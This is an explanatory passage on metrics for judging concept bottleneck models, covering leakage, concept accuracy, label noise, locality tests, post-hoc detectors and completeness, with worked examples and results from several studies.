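# Metrics for the Quality of Learned Concept Representations

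## Concept bottleneck models and what can go wrong in a concept layer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts that people named in advance, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then predicts its answer from those concept values. A user can inspect the concept values behind an answer, such as the classification of a photograph as a raven, and can correct a wrong value to get a new answer. Both uses depend on each value in the concept layer representing the concept it is labeled with, which training does not guarantee. Researchers have proposed several families of metrics to check whether this holds, and the metrics often disagree.

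*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its current form. Earlier networks of this kind, built to recognise faces and animals, were less accurate than networks that go straight from input to answer. Koh and colleagues found that the gap had become small on two tasks that later work often reused. One is grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), with ten clinical concepts. The other is telling apart 200 bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), with 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape.

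### The two parts and how to train them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The *concept encoder* g maps the input x to k concept representations, one for each of the concepts with true values c1 to ck. The *label predictor* f maps those representations to a prediction of the task label y, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). An ordinary network becomes a CBM with two simple changes, resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that pulls each unit toward its concept. Annotators have to label the concepts in the training data, but at test time the model needs only x. Concept accuracy measures how well g(x) predicts the true concepts, and task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) predicts y.

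Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the pair. *Independent* training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concepts, so the label predictor first meets a predicted concept at test time. *Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs. *Joint* training fits both parts at once, by minimising a single loss summed over the training examples:

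total loss = task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [sum over the k concepts of concept loss(predicted concept, true concept)]

The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

Under joint training, the task error reaches the encoder, which can then shift its concept values to help the label predictor as long as the concept loss does not rise too much. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured a lower task error for the joint model (19.9%) than for the independent (24.0%) and sequential (24.3%) models, while an ordinary network had an error of 17.5%. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 paper, joint training usually gives the best task performance, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential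 training has the drawbacks of both. The results from Koh and colleagues fit this pattern only in part, since their joint model also had the lowest concept error on CUB (3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two).

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) show the harm from joint training more clearly with a more controlled comparison in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained a model whose encoder saw only small image patches, once with the task loss and once without it. They then froze the concept scores and fitted a *probe*, a separate classifier trained to read some quantity out of a representation. Adding the task loss put more information about the species into the concept scores, raising the probe's accuracy at recovering the species from 43% to 55%, but it lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

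### What the label predictor receives

CBMs also differ in what passes between the two parts. In a *hard* CBM, the label predictor receives binary concept values. In a *soft* CBM it receives probabilities between 0 and 1, and in a *logit* CBM it receives unbounded scores, which a sigmoid function can convert to probabilities for people to read. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 and a score of 4 to about 0.98, so the label predictor can receive quite different numbers for two inputs whose concept probabilities are both high. Koh and colleagues used logits for their joint CUB model. Switching to probabilities raised the task error from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that squashing the scores made optimisation harder.

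*Concept embedding models* (CEMs) go further and give each concept a vector. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, the encoder computes two vectors for every concept from the input, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and predicts from the pair a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

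p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

for each concept. The loss has the same form as in joint training: a task term plus a weighted concept term, with the concept term applied to p. A user of the model sees k probabilities, while the label predictor works with k whole vectors. Since both vectors depend on the input, the mixture can vary a great deal between two images even if p is exactly 1 for both.

*Hybrid* models add a side channel, which consists of extra units that carry information from the input to the label predictor and have no concept labels. The side channel is meant to improve accuracy, because annotators rarely label everything that a task needs. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) puts a range of such designs, including CEMs, into one framework with a concept predictor, a side-channel predictor and a task predictor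 that takes both as input. Nothing in the framework forces the task predictor to use the concepts, so in the extreme case it ignores them and relies on the side channel alone.

A spare unit may fail to capture the information that the labelled concepts leave out, and so may not keep that information out of the labelled units. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a spare unit on a toy task with one unlabelled concept. The unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept across training runs, and it sometimes picked up information about the labelled concepts.

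### Interventions, leakage and incomplete concept sets

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one, usually the true one, and recomputes the task prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak. If its size is changed from "medium" to "large" and everything else is held fixed, the model's answer may change from crow to raven. This change happens inside the model and is not evidence of cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's value for "swelling" can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, although inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis.

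How to intervene depends on the representation. In hard and soft CBMs, one replaces the concept's value with 0 or 1. In a CEM, one sets p to 0 or 1, which selects v⁻ or v⁺. Logits have no obvious replacement value, since a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that this fix hides a deeper problem. If a representation also encodes other things about the input, the concept's true value does not determine what the representation should be, so no replacement value is correct.

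The remaining terms use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. For example, the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A photograph of the result removes all of it, so the mutual information between the two is one bit. Seeing an unrelated coin toss removes none of it, so the mutual information between the two tosses is zero. I(A; B | C) is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known.

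*Leakage* is information in a concept representation, about the task or other concepts, beyond what the true concept value carries. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concept values cannot separate them. But an encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, which lets a label predictor identify the animal by comparing the two probabilities. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a representation shares more information with the task label y than the true concept does, and interconcept leakage occurs when the representations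 share more information with one another than the true concepts do.

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also occur without it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise the digits 4 and 5 on a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. Both concepts were therefore always absent, so their true labels could not help with any task. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the encoder was trained without the task labels. A label predictor trained afterwards on the encoder's two probabilities still reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. This happened because a predicted probability depends on how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundary, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit, so some leakage comes with any continuous score.

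An *incomplete concept set* is a set of annotated concepts that lacks some of the information needed to predict the task label. Formally, I(y; x | c) > 0, meaning that the input x provides information about the label y beyond what the concepts c provide. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that the biopsy concepts don't cover.

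Incomplete concept sets make leakage worse, and Mahinpei and colleagues measured by how much. They used the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If two black-winged birds score 0.9 and 0.4 for "black wings" and two other birds score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The experiment's task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for the signs of only two. A network given only those two true labels reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest possible from that information. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concept representations predicted the missing third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, although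 the true concepts contain no information about it.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept set is incomplete.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a concept layer is faithful usually mean several things. Faithfulness is the match between a layer's labels and what the model does, which can mean either what it detects or what it uses. The labels can match one without matching the other. It helps to separate four questions.

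The representation should match the concept label, so the value for "black wings" should be high when the wings are black and low when they are not. The concept loss trains for this directly, and the 3% concept errors on CUB suggest that it works, at least on images like those in the training set. However, an encoder can get the value right from the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues describe a model that predicts "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole, so the score is accurate, but a person looking at the beak would not recognise the evidence behind it.

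Almudévar and colleagues stress that a representation can encode all of a concept without encoding only that concept. Standard CBM training rewards encoding the whole concept but has no term that penalizes encoding anything else. A representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss, so they argue that a CBM has no real bottleneck.

Whether the concepts suffice to predict the answer depends on the task and the annotations, and no encoder can change it, but it affects what one should infer from high task accuracy. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained joint x-ray models with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the predictor had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80 on the arthritis grade. The joint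 models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Since a single concept does not suffice, the single-concept models must be using information beyond the concept's true value.

**The label predictor may not use the concepts as their names suggest.** It might ignore them, or rely on information encoded in their exact values that their names don't describe. In a side-channel model, it might bypass them. Debot and Marra illustrate the last case with a linear label predictor that has one unlabelled unit encoding the answer. Its weights are easy to read, and they show that the concepts play no part in the prediction. Debot and Marra propose replacing the side channel with something that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

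Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of a CEM's accuracy a probe could recover from the probabilities shown to the user. On CUB with the standard concept labels, the CEM identified 76.9% of the birds and the probe 69.7%. A probe on the CEM's internal vectors got 75.0%, so most of the information missing from the probabilities was in the vectors. An ordinary joint CBM got 72.6% and its probe 69.0%. This smaller gap may partly reflect differences in how the model and probe were fitted.

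A gap of this kind reveals information that bypasses the visible scores, but it cannot reveal a private code within them, because the probe can learn that code too. To test for such a code, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several CBMs separately on the same concepts and connected the encoder of one to the label predictor of another. If the "black wings" score represents black wings in both models, the swap should reduce accuracy only slightly. On CUB, with λ at 1, it lowered the accuracy of joint CBMs by half a percentage point on average. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, the original models stayed nearly perfect as λ was lowered, while the swapped ones fell to chance.

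Agreement with the true concepts also collapsed in those models, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would have caught them too. The CUB result is reassuring about private codes that differ between training runs, but less so about a code that every run learns, such as one the dataset makes useful, because swapped parts would share it.

### A small model to score

The trouble is easiest to see in a model small enough to write out. Let c1 and c2 be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the task label be y = c1 OR c2, so that y is 1 unless both coins are 0. A *leaky model* has an encoder that produces these two values:

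concept 1: 0.05 + 0.8·c1 + 0.1·c2

concept 2: 0.05 + 0.8·c2 + 0.1·c1

Its label predictor outputs 1 when the value for concept 1 exceeds 0.10, and 0 otherwise. A second model, the *clean model*, has an encoder that passes on the true values of c1 and c2 and a label predictor that computes their OR. The four combinations of c1 and c2 are equally likely.

| c1 | c2 | y | Leaky model: concept 1 | Leaky model: concept 2 | Leaky model: answer | Clean model: concepts | Clean model: answer |
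|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The leaky model's value for concept 1 is above the usual threshold of 0.5 exactly when c1 is 1, and the same holds for concept 2, so its concept accuracy is 100%. Its task accuracy is also 100%, because its answers match y in every row. The clean model has the same two scores.

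Yet the leaky model's label predictor never uses the value for concept 2. Its only information about c2 comes from the extra 0.1 in the value for concept 1, which raises that value from 0.05 to 0.15, past the threshold of 0.10. In the second row, the model answers 1 because the value for concept 1 is 0.15. A person looking at the layer would see concept 1 at 0.15, apparently absent, and concept 2 at 0.85, apparently present, and would naturally attribute the answer to the value for concept 2.

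The leaky model passes on two of the four questions: its values match their labels once thresholded, and the two concepts suffice for the answer, since y is a function of them. It fails on the other two because each value carries information beyond its own concept, and the label predictor does not use the concepts as their names suggest. The clean model passes on all four. An incomplete concept set does not explain the leakage here.

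The concept loss would do little to prevent leakage. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no concepts, the leaky values give an average loss of 0.107 nats per concept (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An encoder that always output 0.10 for "absent" and 0.90 for "present", with no leakage, would have a loss of 0.105. Havasi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, with a model doing slightly worse on the concepts and much better on the task.

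Parisini and colleagues found something similar in soft CBMs they trained on a synthetic task that was also c1 OR c2. At λ = 1, the values for concept 1 formed separate clusters by the other concept and the task label. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like that of the task label than that of the concept. Real networks are noisier than the leaky model, but they can also have equal accuracies and different representations, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*.

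## Concept accuracy and the evidence a concept is detected from

The most direct test of a concept layer compares its values with human labels for the same inputs. For a yes-or-no concept, a predicted probability of 0.5 or more usually counts as "present". A true positive (TP) is an input where the model's answer and the label are both "present", and a true negative (TN) is one where both are "absent". A false positive (FP) is a "present" answer with an "absent" label, and a false negative (FN) is the reverse. Two common scores are

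accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 combines precision (the share of "present" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of "present" labels that the model finds), and it ignores true negatives. AUC needs no threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. *Concept accuracy* normally means the accuracy for each concept, averaged over all k concepts. *All-concepts-correct accuracy* is much stricter, since it counts an input as correct only if the model gets all k concepts right.

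The choice of score matters most for rare concepts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 knee x-rays show a bone spur. One detector labels every x-ray "absent". Another detects 40 of the 50 spurs but also reports a spur in 60 x-rays that have none.

| | Always "absent" | Finds 40 spurs, with 60 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.53 |
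| AUC (answers scored 0 or 1, ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Accuracy can rank a useless detector above a useful one. This is a practical problem on CUB. Margeloiu and colleagues explain that the dataset splits an attribute such as wing colour into a series of yes-or-no concepts, one for each colour. Most of these concepts are absent from any given bird, so a detector can be fairly accurate by predicting "absent" most of the time.

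Averaging over concepts also hides failures. If 111 of 112 detectors are perfect and the last one performs at chance, concept accuracy is still above 99.5%. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports such a detector in a synthetic benchmark of robot pictures, where the model recognised one concept only at chance and that concept needed correcting most often.

### What the labels allow

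All of these scores are computed as if the labels were correct. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and examined the ten most frequent datasets. They looked for noisy labels (annotator errors or uncertainty), missing labels (values that nobody recorded), and subjective concepts (ones on which competent people can disagree).

| Dataset | Task | Concepts | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
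|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | bird species | 312 | 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animal species | 85 | 22 | yes | yes | |
| CelebA | facial attributes | 40 | 21 | yes | | yes |
| SkinCon | type of skin lesion | 48 | 15 | yes | | yes |
| Derm7pt | melanoma | 7 | 10 | | | yes |
| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 14 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OAI | severity of arthritis | 10 | 6 | not checkable | yes | |
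| PH2 | melanoma | 7 | 4 | | | yes |
| CEBaB | restaurant rating | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | material texture | 47 | 4 | | | yes |

No dataset is free of all three problems, and CUB, which more than half of the papers use, has every one of them.

Simple arithmetic shows what noise does to the score. Suppose a detector is right with probability a, and a fraction r of the test labels are wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

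a·(1 − r) + (1 − a)·r

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A detector that learned to repeat all the annotators' mistakes would score 100%.

Such repeatable mistakes are likely on CUB, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, point out that these labels can be wrong for a particular photograph, because part of the bird may be out of frame and because plumage changes with sex and age. A detector that correctly leaves out a tail that isn't in the picture is marked wrong.

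For CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays, a program extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, marking each finding as present, absent or uncertain. Many reports leave some findings unmentioned. Furby and colleagues followed a convention that counts uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Radiologists labelled the validation and test images directly. Models trained on these data reached an average concept accuracy of 75%, and some of the shortfall may come from detectors that learned the program's labels well, since those labels can differ from the radiologists' own.

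Subjective concepts may have no correct label in borderline cases, such as a CelebA face that is only arguably "smiling". For these cases, accuracy measures a detector's agreement with a particular group of annotators.

### When every concept has to be right

A per-concept accuracy in the high nineties can be too low when a decision depends on many concepts at once. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test of this from completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. That makes 27 concepts, and the task label is their logical AND, so wrongly marking one concept absent is enough to reject a valid board.

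If each of m concepts is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − ε)^m

With m = 27, an error rate of 1% per concept causes at least one mistake on 24% of boards, and a rate of 2.5% causes at least one on about half. Each detector would need about 99.8% accuracy to get all 27 concepts right on 95% of boards.

The trained detectors did somewhat better than this formula predicts. On images with 50 pixels per cell, concept accuracy was 97.5%, and 25.4% of boards had at least one wrong concept, about half the predicted share. At 10 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is hard to read, concept accuracy was 92.3%, and 58.7% of boards had at least one wrong concept, compared with a predicted 88%. The errors cluster because the model first reads the digits, and one misread digit can make the concepts for its row, column and block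 all wrong. The model read digits with 99.7% accuracy at 50 pixels per cell and 98.9% at 10. Applying the same formula to the 81 digits gives about 22% and 59%, close to the observed shares.

When aiming for 99% accuracy on the boards it decided by itself, a standard CBM could decide 80% of all boards with the sharper images but only 59% with the blurred ones.

The formula assumes independent errors, so it may not apply to CUB. With independent errors, a 3.1% error rate on 112 concepts would leave only 3% of birds with every concept right, yet the joint model of Koh and colleagues identified about 80% of the birds. Its label predictor may tolerate some wrong concepts, but the errors probably also cluster in the same images. All photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so an encoder that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without using evidence from the wing,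 the beak or the tail.

### Accurate values from the wrong part of the image

Researchers first looked for this fault with *saliency maps*, which score each pixel by its effect on an output, usually using gradients. Margeloiu and colleagues computed such maps for CUB concepts in 2021. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg under all three saliency methods they tried. They chose training images for which the models predicted the concepts correctly, and they got the same result from joint and independent training, so the task loss cannot be the whole explanation. But they suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks, and a handful of example images can't establish how often the fault occurs.

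*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reported that concepts with similar predicted values often have similar maps. For one sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked much alike. A user who checked only the breast map might conclude that the model had used the right evidence.

Furby and colleagues then asked whether CBMs always do this or whether CUB caused it. They generated three versions of a dataset, each with 10,000 images that each show three playing cards. The cards were the concepts, and the task was to identify the poker hand. In two versions, the model had to recognise all 52 cards in many combinations. The third version used only 11 cards, and each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, similar to how CUB assigns concepts to species.

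Concept accuracy was nearly perfect in all three versions, though an encoder that always predicted "absent" would score 94% with 52 cards and 73% with 11. The restricted version, which used fixed hands, had the highest accuracy (99.99%, against 99.93% and 99.91%), but its encoder relied on the wrong evidence. With varied hands, 70–80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the correct card, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly over the three cards. With fixed hands, this share was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which name belonged to which card. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the encoder did learn to locate it.

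Even the saliency share can be misleading. The five of clubs had a high share in the restricted version, but Furby and colleagues did not count it as a success because so much saliency from *other* concepts also landed on that card. Results were weaker throughout on real x-rays, where the average share of saliency inside the regions radiologists had outlined did not exceed 40% for any concept.

### Changing the input outside the concept's region

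A more direct test is to change pixels that should not matter and see whether the concept value changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines three metrics based on this test. Each uses a concept's *local region*, a smallest set of input features that determines the concept, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". The encoder gives concept j the value gⱼ(x) on input x.

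*Locality leakage* is the largest change that an adversary can cause from outside the region:

average over concepts j of [ max over x′ of |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| ], where x′ equals x inside the region of j

Despite its name, this metric does not measure leakage of extra information about the task or other concepts. *Locality intervention* uses the same formula but takes x′ from any image in the dataset with the same true value of concept j. This keeps the inputs realistic but no longer holds the region fixed, so a detector that is merely less sure about small or blurred tails would also get a worse score. *Locality masking* blanks out a region and records the average change in gⱼ. The change should be large when the mask covers the region of j (relevant masking) and close to zero when it covers an unrelated concept's region (irrelevant masking).

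We can score the small two-coin model by treating the coins as the input. In the leaky model, flipping c2 while c1 stays fixed moves the value for concept 1 by 0.1, so locality intervention is 0.1. If masking sets a coin to 0, relevant masking gives 0.4 and irrelevant masking gives 0.05. The clean model scores 0, 0.5 and 0 on the same three metrics. The metrics separate the two models but make the fault look minor, even though the shift of 0.1 determines the leaky model's answer whenever c1 is 0.

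In their main experiment, Raman and colleagues used images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position gave no information about the others, so the models had no statistical reason to use the wrong evidence. They trained convolutional encoders with three to seven layers until every model had perfect concept and task accuracy. To compute locality leakage, they used gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes outside each region.

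Locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every model, and above 0.9 in the seven-layer models on all four datasets. Deeper models generally had more leakage, even when Raman and colleagues fixed the number of parameters or the size of the image area that a unit can respond to. Longer training raised both accuracy and leakage. Weight decay reduced leakage to 0.5, but it also reduced accuracy. The effect of depth seems to be specific to convolutional networks, since it did not appear in fully connected ones.

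Adversarial changes can mislead many image classifiers that work well on ordinary pictures, so high locality leakage may not mean that a model uses the wrong evidence on ordinary images. On synthetic images, a seven-layer model had the worst possible locality leakage, 1.00, yet masking an irrelevant shape moved its concept values by only 0.05, against 0.50 for the relevant shape. Under ordinary changes, then, it mostly used the right evidence. A CEM had lower locality leakage (0.72) but responded almost equally to irrelevant and relevant masks (0.36 and 0.38). Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of their lower locality leakage, but the seven-layer model did better on the masking test.

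The evidence from real photographs is harder to dismiss. On CUB, masking the part that a concept names changed the standard model's prediction by 0.113 on average, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same when the tail was blacked out. The encoder had presumably inferred the colour from the head and body, which improves accuracy on CUB because some photographs don't show the tail. The gap was wider on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons as concepts, at 0.144 against 0.095.

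Raman and colleagues also give a theorem for when such inference is enough. Suppose there are s rules of the form "if concept i has this value, then concept j has that value". Each rule is right at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, and its condition holds with probability at least β. Then some predictor of concept j that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

With ten rules that are 98% reliable and each apply to 30% of inputs, the bound is 4.8%, so an encoder could exceed 95% accuracy on a concept without using any evidence of the concept itself. The exact bound assumes that the rules' conditions are independent, because the proof multiplies their probabilities, but the general point fits the playing-card results. It also fits another experiment, in which models trained on more varied combinations of concepts had better locality intervention scores on the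 synthetic images, CUB and COCO.

The *impurity scores* did not detect this fault. These scores test whether learned concept representations predict other concepts better than the true labels do, either one representation at a time (the oracle score) or in groups (the niche score). Raman and colleagues computed both for the models of different depths on the two-shape images. The oracle score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche score between 0.41 and 0.47, which indicates little or no impurity, although locality leakage varied widely across the same models. The impurity scores use only ordinary inputs, on which the concept values were right and carried almost no extra information, so they don't measure how a value would respond to a changed background.

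The two kinds of fault can still occur together. In the playing-card study, the oracle score was 0.26 for the fixed hands, compared with 0.19 and 0.21 for the varied ones. When an encoder confuses concepts because they always appear together, its values can also carry information about the wrong cards, which an impurity score can detect.

### Detectors trained on data unlike the task

So far the concept labels have come from the same dataset as the task. Developers often build *post-hoc* CBMs without such labels. They freeze a trained network and fit a simple detector for each concept to the network's internal activations. A label predictor then uses the detectors' scores to infer the task label. Developers either train the detectors on a separate dataset that has concept labels, or label the task images automatically with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text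 fits an image.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the detectors faithful if they minimise the expected concept loss on the task's own data. If a(x) stands for the frozen network's activations and π for the detectors, this means minimising

average over (x, c) from the task distribution of loss(π(a(x)), c)

Faithfulness, in the sense of what the layer detects, differs little from concept accuracy, except that it requires inputs and true labels from the task. It does not restrict the evidence a detector uses, so a detector that infers tail colour from the head can count as faithful as long as the two are correlated in the task data.

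Task accuracy is no substitute for this check. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the detectors with random, meaningless directions. With enough of them, task accuracy approached that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. This happens because random directions can preserve the information in the activations. If the activations span only m dimensions, for example, measurements along m random directions almost certainly determine them completely, so a label predictor can reconstruct the activations even though the directions have no meaning.

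They next trained detectors on different sources and tested them on synthetic images of a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture. They compared a label predictor trained on the detectors' scores with a fixed "oracle" predictor that applied the true rule from concepts to classes.

| Source of the concept training data | Concept accuracy on that source | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, oracle predictor |
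|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
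| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor solved the task every time, regardless of what the detectors had learned. Detectors trained on abstract patterns scored 98% on similar patterns, but on the task their outputs were of little use as inputs to the true rule.

The table also shows the limits of a single threshold. Detectors trained on images where all the objects shared the concept had only 70% concept accuracy on the task, yet the oracle reached 99% with them. Their directions in activation space were nearly right, so they probably ranked the images well but gave scores on the wrong side of the cut-off. They would have scored better on AUC. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, concept accuracy was 85% but the oracle was barely above guessing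 (3%). Schmalwasser and colleagues noticed that Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, so this may be the bone-spur problem again, with many correct "absent" answers raising the average.

Random label errors did little damage. The detectors trained with a quarter of the labels flipped agreed with those labels 75% of the time but with the truth 98% of the time, almost exactly as the noise formula predicts. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a condition on the label errors. For a linear detector trained to its optimum, wrong labels do no harm if

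average over task inputs of (wrong label − true label) · activation = 0

for every activation. Errors unrelated to the activations cancel out. A labeller that reports "boat" whenever there is water makes errors that follow the activations, and the detector learns them. (Random flips do not meet the condition exactly, since they also pull the predicted probabilities toward one half, but they don't change which side of one half is correct.) As a way to rank labellers, however, the size of this correlation did poorly. It favoured Grounding DINO over CLIP and DINOv3, and the oracle predictor did worst with Grounding DINO.

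Their check for shifted data is more promising, because it needs no concept labels from the task. They train a classifier to tell the activations of the two datasets apart. If its error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across the synthetic datasets, the correlation between the divergence and the detectors' actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. It was above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, although a comparison of two datasets is weak evidence for a general claim. The check can indicate that the detectors may fail on the task, but not which concepts are wrong.

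Faithfulness in this sense is separate from leakage, since detectors can be faithful and still leak. The detectors trained on true task labels had a concept loss of zero on the task, but the learned label predictor still used extra information in their scores, with a value of 0.56 on a leakage measure called NICC. Detectors trained on abstract patterns had a concept loss of 0.49 and a lower NICC, 0.41. The reverse case, unfaithful detectors without leakage, holds largely by definition. The oracle predictor has an NICC of zero however bad the detectors are, because it applies a fixed rule and cannot learn to use extra information.

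### What concept accuracy can detect

When labels are reliable and come from the task's own data, a low score is strong evidence that a value doesn't represent the concept it is named after. The detector may never have learned the concept, may have learned a labeller's systematic mistakes, or may have stopped working when the images changed. Reporting F1 or AUC for each concept, alongside the score of a baseline that always predicts "absent", reveals most of the failures that an average hides.

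A high score doesn't rule out leakage. The leaky and clean models both have perfect accuracy, F1, AUC and all-concepts-correct accuracy, and trained networks with equal concept accuracy can also differ in leakage. These scores don't involve the label predictor, so they would stay the same if it ignored every concept. Detecting a concept from the wrong evidence lowers them only when the test data break the correlation the detector relies on. A detector that infers tail colour from the head will score well on any test set from the same distribution as CUB, but will fail on birds whose heads and tails don't pair in the usual way.

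## Completeness scores

Concept accuracy compares each value with its own label, so it doesn't measure whether the values together contain enough information to predict the answer. Researchers call such a concept set *complete*, but they use the word for three different properties. Two concern the annotated concepts and the task, and one concerns a trained model.

### What "complete" can mean

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0. Here H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the task label Y that remains for someone who knows all the true concept values C, so a complete set determines the label exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga asks for less, namely that I(Y; X | C), the information that the input adds to the concepts, is close to zero, even if some uncertainty about the label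 remains. An identity links the two conditions:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

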